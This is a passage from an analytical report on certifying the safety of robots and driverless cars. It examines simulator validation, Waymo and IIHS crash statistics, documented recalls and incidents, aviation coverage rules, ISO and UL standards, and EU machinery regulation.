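A high correlation also doesn't show that the failure rates are right. If the real failure rates on three tasks are 2, 4 and 6 per cent and the simulated ones are 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the correlation is perfect, yet the simulator misses half the failures. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing the best of three policies, but not for the sum of errors that He and colleagues use, which depends on the size of the gap between simulation and reality. The correlations from these two studies can't be used in the formula for saving real trials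 either, because they compare averages over many runs, and averaging removes much of the disagreement between individual trials.

### Whether simulation removes the burden or moves it

Simulation makes it cheaper to test robots in many conditions. X Square Robot's benchmark has 44 tasks and varies lighting, objects, instructions, table height and cameras. The strongest policy's average success rate fell from 53.9 per cent in conditions similar to its training to 34.3 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The drop varied widely by task. Success at putting fruit in a basket fell only from 97.5 to 87.5 per cent, while success at putting a cup on a plate fell from 90 per cent to zero. Finding this difference with real robots would have required rebuilding the scene for every trial.

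The difficulty lies in showing that a simulator is accurate enough to certify rare failures. For any set of scenarios,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of scenarios that end safely in simulation but harmfully in reality.

A tester can estimate that share by running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. If none of n pairs shows such a disagreement, the zero-failure rule limits the share to 3/n, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 real trials. If none of those trials ended in harm, they would have supported the same limit on the rate of harm without a simulator. Simulation therefore doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed if testers validate the simulator only by comparing outcomes.

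Engineers can learn far more about a simulator's accuracy by comparing measurements instead of outcomes. For example, they might record that the real gripper passed 43 millimetres from a hand and the simulated one 45, rather than only that both runs ended safely. A few hundred such comparisons might show that the simulator is usually within 5 millimetres. Extending that result to one run in a million still requires an assumption about how large the rare errors can be. That is hard to judge because a small difference in contact can change everything that follows, as it can with folded glasses.

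A validated simulator can be reused across tasks. If the friction of a greasy counter is right, it is right for every recipe and every version of the software, so the cost of measuring it does not grow with the number of tasks. But measurements from tidy flats don't show how the simulator performs on a farm kitchen with dogs and an uneven floor, so somebody has to take new ones there. The real-world work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of environment types, as it does with separate guarantees for each type.

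A simulator can be much less accurate when it is used to find failures for engineers to fix. It is still valuable if only one in ten of the failures it predicts is real. Engineers can recreate ten scenes on a real robot in an afternoon, whereas a one-in-a-million failure takes about two years of one-minute trials to appear in a test kitchen.

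## What robots in service have shown in new places and conditions

A robot in service meets each condition as often as it really occurs, so its record doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy or a tester's choice of scenarios. Driverless cars have the best public data of any embodied AI system. In the United States, their makers have to report crashes to the government. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, also publishes how far its cars drive.

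### Waymo's record and its benchmark

Waymo (2026) reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in five metropolitan areas, to the end of June 2026. The rates on Waymo's safety data page work out to about 183 injury crashes for its cars and about 1,024 for human drivers over that distance. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures are 3 and 58.

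The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so it weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Comparing a fleet with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

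Drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The comparison also ignores the time of day because the official distances are annual averages, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, who argues that a meaningful assessment has to account for region, road type and hour.

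### An independent count

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A slight knock that broke an expensive sensor did not count. They classed 22 per cent of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no driver. That is 68 per cent fewer than human drivers had over the same distance.

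For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods treat unreported crashes differently, but both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies write themselves. Both figures also include some benefit from empty cars. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt.

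The results for each city are much less certain than the total. The last column of the table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated as if the human rate were exact.

| City, to the end of 2024 | Million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
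| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 270% more |

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's announcement of the study. According to the announcement, the sample in Austin was also small. One fewer crash there would have turned the 4 per cent increase into a 48 per cent reduction. The Austin data are compatible with a car far safer than a human driver and with one more than three times as dangerous.

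San Francisco's small reduction probably comes more from the human data than from the cars. Waymo (2025) notes that police records in California miss many crashes that damage only property, which makes human drivers look safer. The institute's comparison area also includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. For injury crashes, which the police record more completely, the reduction in San Francisco was about 76 per cent.

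### What a strong average leaves open about a new city

Austin's result became much clearer after 20 million more miles. The next table uses Waymo's injury-crash figures to June 2026, with counts calculated from its published rates.

| City | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 180 | 71% | 62% to 78% |
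| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 553 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 167 | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 68 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 56 | 87% | 74% to 95% |

The table is some evidence that performance carries over between cities. Waymo's rate varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, a spread that could easily arise by chance. The human rate varied more than threefold, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so most of the differences between the reductions come from the human rate.

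The 82 per cent average is a poor forecast for the next city, because San Francisco has 30 per cent of the miles but nearly 60 per cent of the injury crashes that Waymo calculates it avoided. In a city where people drive as safely as in Phoenix, the same cars would show a smaller benefit. Waymo chose the five cities, and none of them gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies' cars.

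Serious crashes are rarer, so their rate takes longer to assess in a new place. The fleet had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Austin, where human drivers would have had 3.6, that chance is about 3 per cent. Of the cities without a serious crash, only Los Angeles, where about ten were expected, has a record that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

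By the zero-failure rule, a fleet entering a city with Austin's human crash rates would need to drive 0.9 million miles without an injury crash to support a claim that it matches the human rate. The same claim would take 18 million miles without a serious crash or, for deaths, 275 million miles without one in that city alone, based on the national rate. The fleet's record in other cities can reduce these distances only if there is good evidence that the cities are alike.

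### Passing 275 million miles

In June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven just under the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter and would have passed 275 million in early July.

To pass the test, the vehicles must drive the full distance without anyone dying. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes through the end of 2024. Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious crashes but does not report them separately, and it says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. This is consistent with the 2016 calculation that measuring a death rate would take billions of miles.

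The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because dividing them by version would leave too little data for each. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm the service has prevented so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the current version.

Kalra and Paddock used the death rate on all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven relatively few freeway miles. The 82 per cent figure therefore excludes freeways, where Waymo's fleet had some of its most serious problems in 2026.

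### Whether each new city is easier than the last

In November 2025, Waymo announced that it would start driverless operation in Miami that day and in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes the same procedure for every city. The company compares its cars' driving in the new city with an established baseline, looks for unusual local features and adjusts the software where necessary. Waymo says these features are "becoming fewer with every city".

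If that is true, the cost of validating each new place should fall, much as the missing mass falls when a sample grows. The claim is plausible, since a car that has learned to handle trams in one city has less to learn in the next. But the announcement gives no counts. Outsiders could test the claim if they had a list of the features found in each city and the software changes those features required.

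The speed of expansion is rough evidence. The table uses the mileage that Teoh and colleagues reproduce, and Austin's total to December 2025 from an earlier version of Waymo's data page.

| City | First year of driverless miles in the data | Million miles that year | Million miles the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 0.14 | 5.0 |
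| Austin | 2024 | 0.56 | about 10 |

Waymo opened service in its first four cities over about four years, then prepared five at once. Its driverless cars started running in San Antonio around the end of 2025 and took their first passengers there in 2026. On 14 October, the company opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

Service in each new city has grown faster than in the one before, but growth depends on money, permits, demand and the supply of cars as well as on validation. The company publishes only driverless miles, which leaves out the earlier testing with a human at the wheel, whose cost is at issue here. The figures suggest that the effort per city is not rising, but they would look much the same if it had halved or if it had stayed constant while the company hired more testers.

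New places have also continued to expose weaknesses. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, a few months after driverless operation began there. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in May Waymo paused its service in Atlanta while it worked on detecting flooded roads, and paused in Dallas and Houston during severe weather. Heavy rain also occurs outside these cities, but the fleet's earlier miles in Phoenix and coastal California probably included little of it.

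### What testing had missed

The totals show how often the cars crash, and reports of individual incidents help explain what the company's testing missed. In some cases, testers had probably never listed the relevant factor. In others, they knew about each condition but had not tested the combination, or the car handled a familiar condition badly. Companies do not publish their full test lists, so sorting incidents this way is partly guesswork based on the descriptions.

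The best-known case involved Cruise, a driverless-car company that General Motors owned. In October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging the person underneath. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road, and it lost its permits both to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, but it is dangerous when a person is trapped under the car, and probably nobody had listed that as a factor for the manoeuvre.

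**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software in some cars then classified them as blocking the bus, so they moved.

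Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. It finished updating every car on 17 November and filed the recall in December. The fleet had driven more than 50 million miles before August, but the fault did not exist yet, so that driving could not have revealed it.

The update does not seem to have solved the problem. CBT News reported another illegal pass in Texas on 1 December, after the update. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, most of the recorded incidents happened after the update.

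On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. The outage produced so many requests at once that some cars had to wait, a problem that a test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed.

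NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in San Antonio detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and kept driving. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. One passenger quoted by SFist (2026) said the car swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police.

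Waymo replied that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they made about 380,000 passes from 11 April to 18 May, so 13 errors are roughly 1 in 30,000. But most of those passes were probably on city streets, in which case the error rate on freeways was higher. Passes through the same roadworks by cars with the same software are also not independent trials, and the errors were clustered, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area.

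Waymo installed new software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In the autumn its cars entered closed lanes again. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes three cars that entered construction zones in Burlingame, near San Francisco, on separate occasions, and another that tried to get round a police car slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the new recall filing covers 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision.

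On the same day in November, Waymo filed a second recall, this one over an accident on 8 May. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline and reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

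| Incident | Conditions involved | Likeliest gap in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise collision, October 2023 | person under the car, automatic pull-over | unlisted factor |
| School buses, from September 2025 | stopped bus, car predicts that it is in the way | untested combination |
| Power cut, December 2025 | dark signals, many cars asking for help | unlisted factor |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | deep water, faster road | known condition handled badly |
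| Freeway construction, April and May 2026 | closed lane, sometimes another hazard | known condition handled badly |
| Hidden officer, May 2026 | order to stop, blocked view, emerging vehicle | untested combination |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | closed lane | known condition handled badly |

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The collision cannot yet be placed in the table because federal investigations are still open.

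Most of these failures involved things that any driving instructor would mention, such as school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers, so an incomplete list of factors was probably not the main problem. Two or three conditions are enough to describe each failure, which fits the interaction rule. However, the sample is only seven incidents, and the number of conditions depends on how broadly an analyst defines a factor, as it did in the 2016 truck crash.

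Several of the failures depended on the order of events. The car at the junction failed only after it had seen the officer, stopped, and then lost sight of the officer. The cars at the school buses failed by stopping first and changing their decision later. A covering array that listed "officer directing traffic" and "view blocked" could include both and still miss the failure if the view was blocked from the start. A test that ended when the car stopped for the bus would have recorded a pass.

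The repairs are the more worrying part of the record, because similar incidents followed even after engineers had recordings of the school-bus and freeway problems and changed the software. Showing that a fix has reduced construction-zone errors below 1 in 30,000 takes about 90,000 error-free passes. At 10,000 passes a day, the whole fleet could complete those in nine days, but passes on city streets provide little evidence about freeways. Because the cars share software, a fault affects all of them at once. Waymo's recall of May 2025 covered 1,212 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and each of the two in November 2026 covered 4,488.

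### Whether the average hides the danger

Koopman's objection about hot-spots applies to these cases, especially to children getting off a school bus. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates also consider Waymo's published data incomplete.

Waymo answers that its cars now regularly meet difficult situations, including pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. If the cars could not handle many of the situations that people handle, their crash rates would not be so much lower. This is a good argument about common situations. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 involving pedestrians, while Waymo's cars had 15 and 7. If the cars had a serious weakness in ordinary encounters with pedestrians, they would have had more of these crashes.

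The argument is much weaker for rare situations. A hazard that injured someone once every 30 million miles would have added about nine crashes to Waymo's 183 and changed the overall reduction from 82 per cent to 81, too small a change to notice. An illegal pass of a school bus that hurts no one adds nothing to the total, even if a child was in the road moments before.

The incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they do not give a rate. Twelve citations for passing school buses could mean the cars are much worse than human drivers or somewhat better, depending on how many stopped buses they met and how often people commit the same offence. Waymo's safety board looked at the rate for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the filing does not give the figures. To measure a hot-spot, the company would have to publish how often its cars meet stopped buses, closed freeway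 lanes or junctions with an officer, as well as how often they fail there. Its cars record what they meet, so it could probably count these encounters far more easily than any authority could for human drivers.

On total harm, I think the fleet data clearly favour Waymo on the surface streets of its five cities.

They don't show whether the cars are safe around school buses or on freeways. In both settings, the regulators acted on incidents that injured nobody.

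### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have no comparable record. Videos and news stories show humanoids falling over or knocking into things, and the reported mishaps have mostly been minor. But their makers publish little about how many hours the robots work, in how many homes, or with whom nearby. Outsiders lack similar data for most driverless-car companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the necessary mileage.

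A human benchmark would be harder to build for housework than for driving. Police forces record serious car crashes, and governments estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps similar records of how often people carry a bowl past a toddler, or how often they drop it. A robot maker could still report injuries per hour of operation, without claiming that its robot is safer than a person.

A good safety record would support only modest claims at first. If 1,000 home robots each worked two hours a day for a year without injuring anyone, they would log 730,000 hours. Even if those hours counted as independent trials, the zero-failure rule would give an upper bound on the injury rate of about 1 in 240,000 hours. At that rate, a million such robots could injure about 3,000 people a year.

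## What standards and regulators can certify

Robot makers cannot collect years of injury data before their first sale. Customers, insurers and authorities therefore look for a certificate that the robot meets a published standard, or for the maker's own declaration that it meets the law. Either document is reliable only for the tasks and environments that its supporting evidence covers.

### What a certificate asserts

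A certificate gives assurance that a product meets its stated requirements, but it is not by itself a legal guarantee, according to Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a page that reproduces the definition from the ISO/IEC 17000 vocabulary standard. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product makes a declaration instead. The CE mark on machinery sold in Europe is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets EU law, and for most machinery no outsider has to check that claim.

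The requirements usually apply to a whole ODD, but the maker has tested the robot in only part of it. Let w be the share of use that the tests represent, r the failure rate there, and q the failure rate in the rest. The overall failure rate is

wr + (1 − w)q.

Suppose a certifier will accept 2 failures in 10,000 uses, and the tests support a limit of 1 in 10,000 under the conditions they cover. The table shows how reliable the robot has to be under all other conditions.

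| Share of use the tests represent | Highest acceptable failure rate in the rest |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 99 |
| 95% | 1 in 480 |
| 80% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 50% | 1 in 3,300 |

If the tests represent 99 per cent of the conditions in a robot's operational design domain (ODD), the robot can do badly in the rest and still pass. If they represent only 50 per cent, the maker has to assume that the robot fails at most three times as often in untested conditions as in tested ones. A maker who widens the ODD must therefore either run more tests or defend a stronger assumption about untested conditions.

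A software update raises the same question, because r applies to the old version. A certifier who had accepted Waymo's evidence about school buses in July 2025 would have had to judge whether the August release could invalidate it.

### Aviation's coverage rule

Aviation engineers cannot test every combination of inputs to a flight computer either. For their most critical software, they follow a rule for how thoroughly to test the code, called *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). As NIST describes it, every decision in the code and every condition within a decision must take every possible outcome, and testers must show that each condition affects the decision by itself.

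For example, suppose a program lets a robot arm move if no person is near and either the guard is closed or the arm is in slow mode. Four tests satisfy the rule.

| Test | No person near | Guard closed | Slow mode | Arm may move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether a person is near, and their results differ, which shows that this condition affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the guard, and tests 3 and 4 for slow mode. Testing every combination would take eight tests. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests under the rule, compared with 2^n for every combination. With 19 conditions, that is at least 20 tests instead of 524,288.

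NASA requires 100 per cent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for all safety-critical software components and regards it as the minimal set of tests for decisions that change what a program does. Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires it only where a failure could be catastrophic.

Even with so few tests per decision, meeting the criterion is expensive. NIST, citing a NASA study, says it typically takes 85 to 90 per cent or more of the software budget. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, a talk for a US nuclear regulators' workshop, gives a similar split for life-critical aviation software, with 88 per cent of the cost in verification and 12 per cent in writing code, or about seven dollars of verification for each dollar of coding. For consumer software the split is about even. Kuhn's figure covers all verification, including reviews and other kinds of test, so NIST's page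 probably overstates the cost of meeting the coverage criterion alone.

The rule works because programmers wrote the conditions, and a condition that has no effect, or the wrong one, usually points to a mistake. A neural network contains very few such decisions. The code for a ReLU only checks whether a number is positive, which two tests can cover, and every ReLU in the network can share that code. A handful of camera images could therefore fully cover the program that runs a model with 7 billion parameters, probably even if the parameters were random and the robot moved erratically.

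Some testers measure *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. NIST considers it far from clear that this measure has much to do with correctness or safety. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, who studied a network that identifies airport runway signs, found that several key aspects of machine learning are incompatible with aviation's existing assurance standards.

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets no structural coverage target for software whose failure would have only minor effects, so designers can use a neural network where something else catches its mistakes. Robot makers take much the same approach when they certify a protective function but not the learned model.

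### The standards for robots

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | industrial robots | current edition 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | service robots | 2014 edition, with a second edition in final draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | industrial robots that must balance | committee draft, publication planned for about May 2028 |
| ISO 21448 | hazards without a fault, in road vehicles | published 2022 |
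| UL 4600 | safety cases for autonomous products | first published 2020 |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | machinery sold in the EU | applies from 20 January 2027 |

The standards that apply to a robot depend on its purpose. In its draft vocabulary, ISO classifies a robot as industrial, service or medical "according to its intended use". A robot sold as able to do anything could belong to all three classes, which have different standards.

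Part 1 of ISO 10218 treats an industrial robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025) because an arm without a tool or a task has no application yet. Part 1 excludes service robots and household products. Part 2 covers the finished installation, in which an integrator assesses the risks of the particular task, tool and workplace. A user can give a generalist robot a new task in one spoken sentence, with no integrator there to assess it.

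*Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) criticises the standard for organising safety around the "robot cell", a bounded work area, and argues for limits that software adjusts as people and robots move. Sharif's company sells robot-safety technology, so he has a commercial interest in the change, but his description of the standard is fair.

**ISO 13482** is the closest match for a home robot. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. ISO lists the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The 2014 edition treats a robot's wrong decisions as a source of hazards, but the maker still has to work out which decisions could be dangerous. If the robot accepts any instruction, the maker has to consider decisions about everything it might be asked to handle, including food and bleach.

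ISO 25785-1 is a planned standard for robots that can fall on someone if they lose power. According to ISO's proposal, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 leaves out industrial sites, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance. ZDNet Korea reports that the project won approval in May 2025 and has more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for about May 2028.

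The draft would not help the maker of a household humanoid, because ISO limits it to workplaces that the public cannot enter or can enter only with restrictions. ISO refers makers of robots for other settings to ISO 13482. Even in a factory, Part 1 covers only the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover its applications. Another ISO project may eventually narrow these gaps. In April 2026 it had a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots.

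**ISO 21448** covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. For example, the kitchen robot creates a hazard if it correctly follows an instruction to microwave a metal bowl, even though no part has failed. Traditional safety engineering concentrates instead on faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error.

Engineers using the standard classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. The unknown hazardous group presents the same difficulty as the missing mass, and it has no boundary for a robot without an ODD. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot validated for a mapped warehouse aisle but not for the loading dock. Moving it to the dock may require more sensors, operating restrictions, human supervision or new validation targets.

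A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 sets out what that argument should address but doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests or a numerical pass mark. This makes it suitable for new kinds of robot, but developers still need evidence for their claims. The safety case for a robot meant to do anything would have to claim that it is acceptably safe at every task, and an assessor could ask for evidence for every part of that claim.

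*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of automotive and robotics specialists also considered it infeasible to list every scenario in advance. The panel recommended combining several layers of evidence, including simulation, operating data and runtime monitoring, with clearly defined operating limits. This is expert opinion rather than a measured result, but none of the standards above offers an easier approach.

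### Intended use and foreseeable misuse in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application". The maker of a generalist robot must therefore name some applications before the risk assessment can begin.

*Intended use* follows the manufacturer's instructions, while *reasonably foreseeable misuse* departs from them but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer must identify the hazards of both and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must then remove hazards where it can, protect against those it can't remove, and warn users about any remaining risk. Telling parents in the manual to keep children out of the kitchen is not enough, because it is predictable that a child will walk in.

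These two definitions make it hard for a maker to advertise a general-purpose robot and then narrow the claim in the manual. If the instructions say the robot can do any chore, every chore is intended use. If they list ten chores, it is still predictable that a customer will ask for an eleventh. Either way, the maker has to consider the eleventh chore, and the safest design may be a robot that refuses it.

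The Regulation also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". Engineers can define a movement space in centimetres, but if the defined task includes anything a customer might request, the task limit has no effect. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a learned model that stops changing before sale.

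The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires outside assessment for six categories of machinery. One is self-evolving safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A model that only decides how to cook appears to fall outside this category, although its decisions could start a fire.

The definition of a "substantial modification" is narrow for learned software. It includes digital changes only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them and the new risk calls for added guards or protective devices, or for measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An update that teaches a tidying robot to cook might not qualify, because the manufacturer planned it and because a guard would not prevent its main new dangers, such as metal in the microwave. The manufacturer should already have assessed the foreseeable hazards of any behaviour it intended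 the robot to develop.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instructs the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will then appear only in the Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* adds that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the EU's AI Act. The general machinery rules could apply for up to 18 months before the new AI requirements do.

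### Conformity and injury rates

A standard records how a committee of experts agreed to handle the hazards they knew of. A robot that conforms has protection against those hazards, and somebody has checked that the protection works as specified. The committees could draw on decades of accidents for factory arms, but they have had much less to draw on for robots that cook next to children.

Standards also change slowly, while robot software can change weekly. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and the three-year schedule for ISO 25785-1 is fast for ISO, according to Carole Franklin, head of standards development at the US trade association A3, quoted in ZDNet Korea. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies focused on physical safety.

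Conformity and safety can also conflict. Li, Schmitt and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that breaks a traffic rule by crossing a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. Following the rule would be more dangerous.

None of the documents gives an injury rate for the robots that conform to it. To learn whether certification makes robots safer, researchers would need to compare injuries per hour among certified and uncertified robots doing similar work. Makers of humanoids publish too little about their robots' working hours to allow that comparison. Franklin argues more modestly that, although standards are not law, companies have to follow them because customers and regulators can insist on certification.

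### Widening the permitted conditions in steps

Regulators can avoid judging a general claim by first approving a narrow operational design domain (ODD). California did this with driverless taxis. Its Public Utilities Commission admitted Waymo to four programmes between July 2019 and August 2023. The first required a human driver on board, and the last allowed paid driverless rides. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued Waymo a separate deployment permit in September 2021 and has amended it since.

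On 21 November 2025, the department approved a larger area that includes San Diego and Sacramento, along with a new vehicle. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists the permitted conditions, which include freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road. Only the area in this description had changed since March 2025. Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable" but states that it completes a validation process before starting driverless operation in each new area.

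The description covers widely varying conditions. "Freeways" includes both an empty road at noon and a lane closure at night, and Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes on freeways near San Francisco. The state sets the limits, and the company can restrict its operations further on a given day, for instance in certain weather. Regulators can also withdraw permission, as California did with Cruise after the collision of October 2023.

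Extending a robot's approval in small steps can hide exponential growth in the number of approved combinations. Suppose a regulator first approves the kitchen robot for one value of each of the ten factors, which is a single combination, and then allows one more value at a time. After thirty steps, all four values of every factor are approved. Each step adds only one value to the application, but the first adds one new combination and the thirtieth adds 4^9, or 262,144, because the new value can occur with every combination of the other nine factors. If failures depend on only a few factors together, a covering array can test most of what matters in the thirtieth step, but the regulator has to accept that assumption for learned robots.

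This strategy sacrifices generality. A robot approved for three chores in newly built flats may be safe and useful, but makers of generalist robots advertise something broader. Exponent suggests that a less automated system that works reliably in a narrower role may sometimes be more practical.

### Certifying functions that hold for every task

A maker can also certify only a robot's protective functions, such as a force limit or a runtime monitor that stops the arm near people, and leave its tasks out of the certificate. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (February 2026) announced the certification of an industrial arm that works at high speed without a fence. The arm detects objects within its range and adjusts its speed. SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, issued the certificate, which covers ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related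 control systems.

According to Mantis, the arm has 47 safety functions, compared with 17 in the most common robots of its type, and all 47 meet "performance level d". In ISO 13849-1, this level means an average of one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. Under the zero-failure rule, it would take 3 million failure-free hours of testing to support even the weaker figure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects in itself. They can do this because each function is simple and its parts have a reliability record in other machines.

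Like the proof for a runtime monitor, the resulting claim does not depend on the learned model's output. The arm can carry 5 kilograms and move at up to 10 metres per second. At that speed, a 5-kilogram load has 250 joules of energy, as much as if it had fallen five metres. A reliable function that slows the arm when somebody approaches prevents a serious injury whether the arm is packing shoes or sorting bottles.

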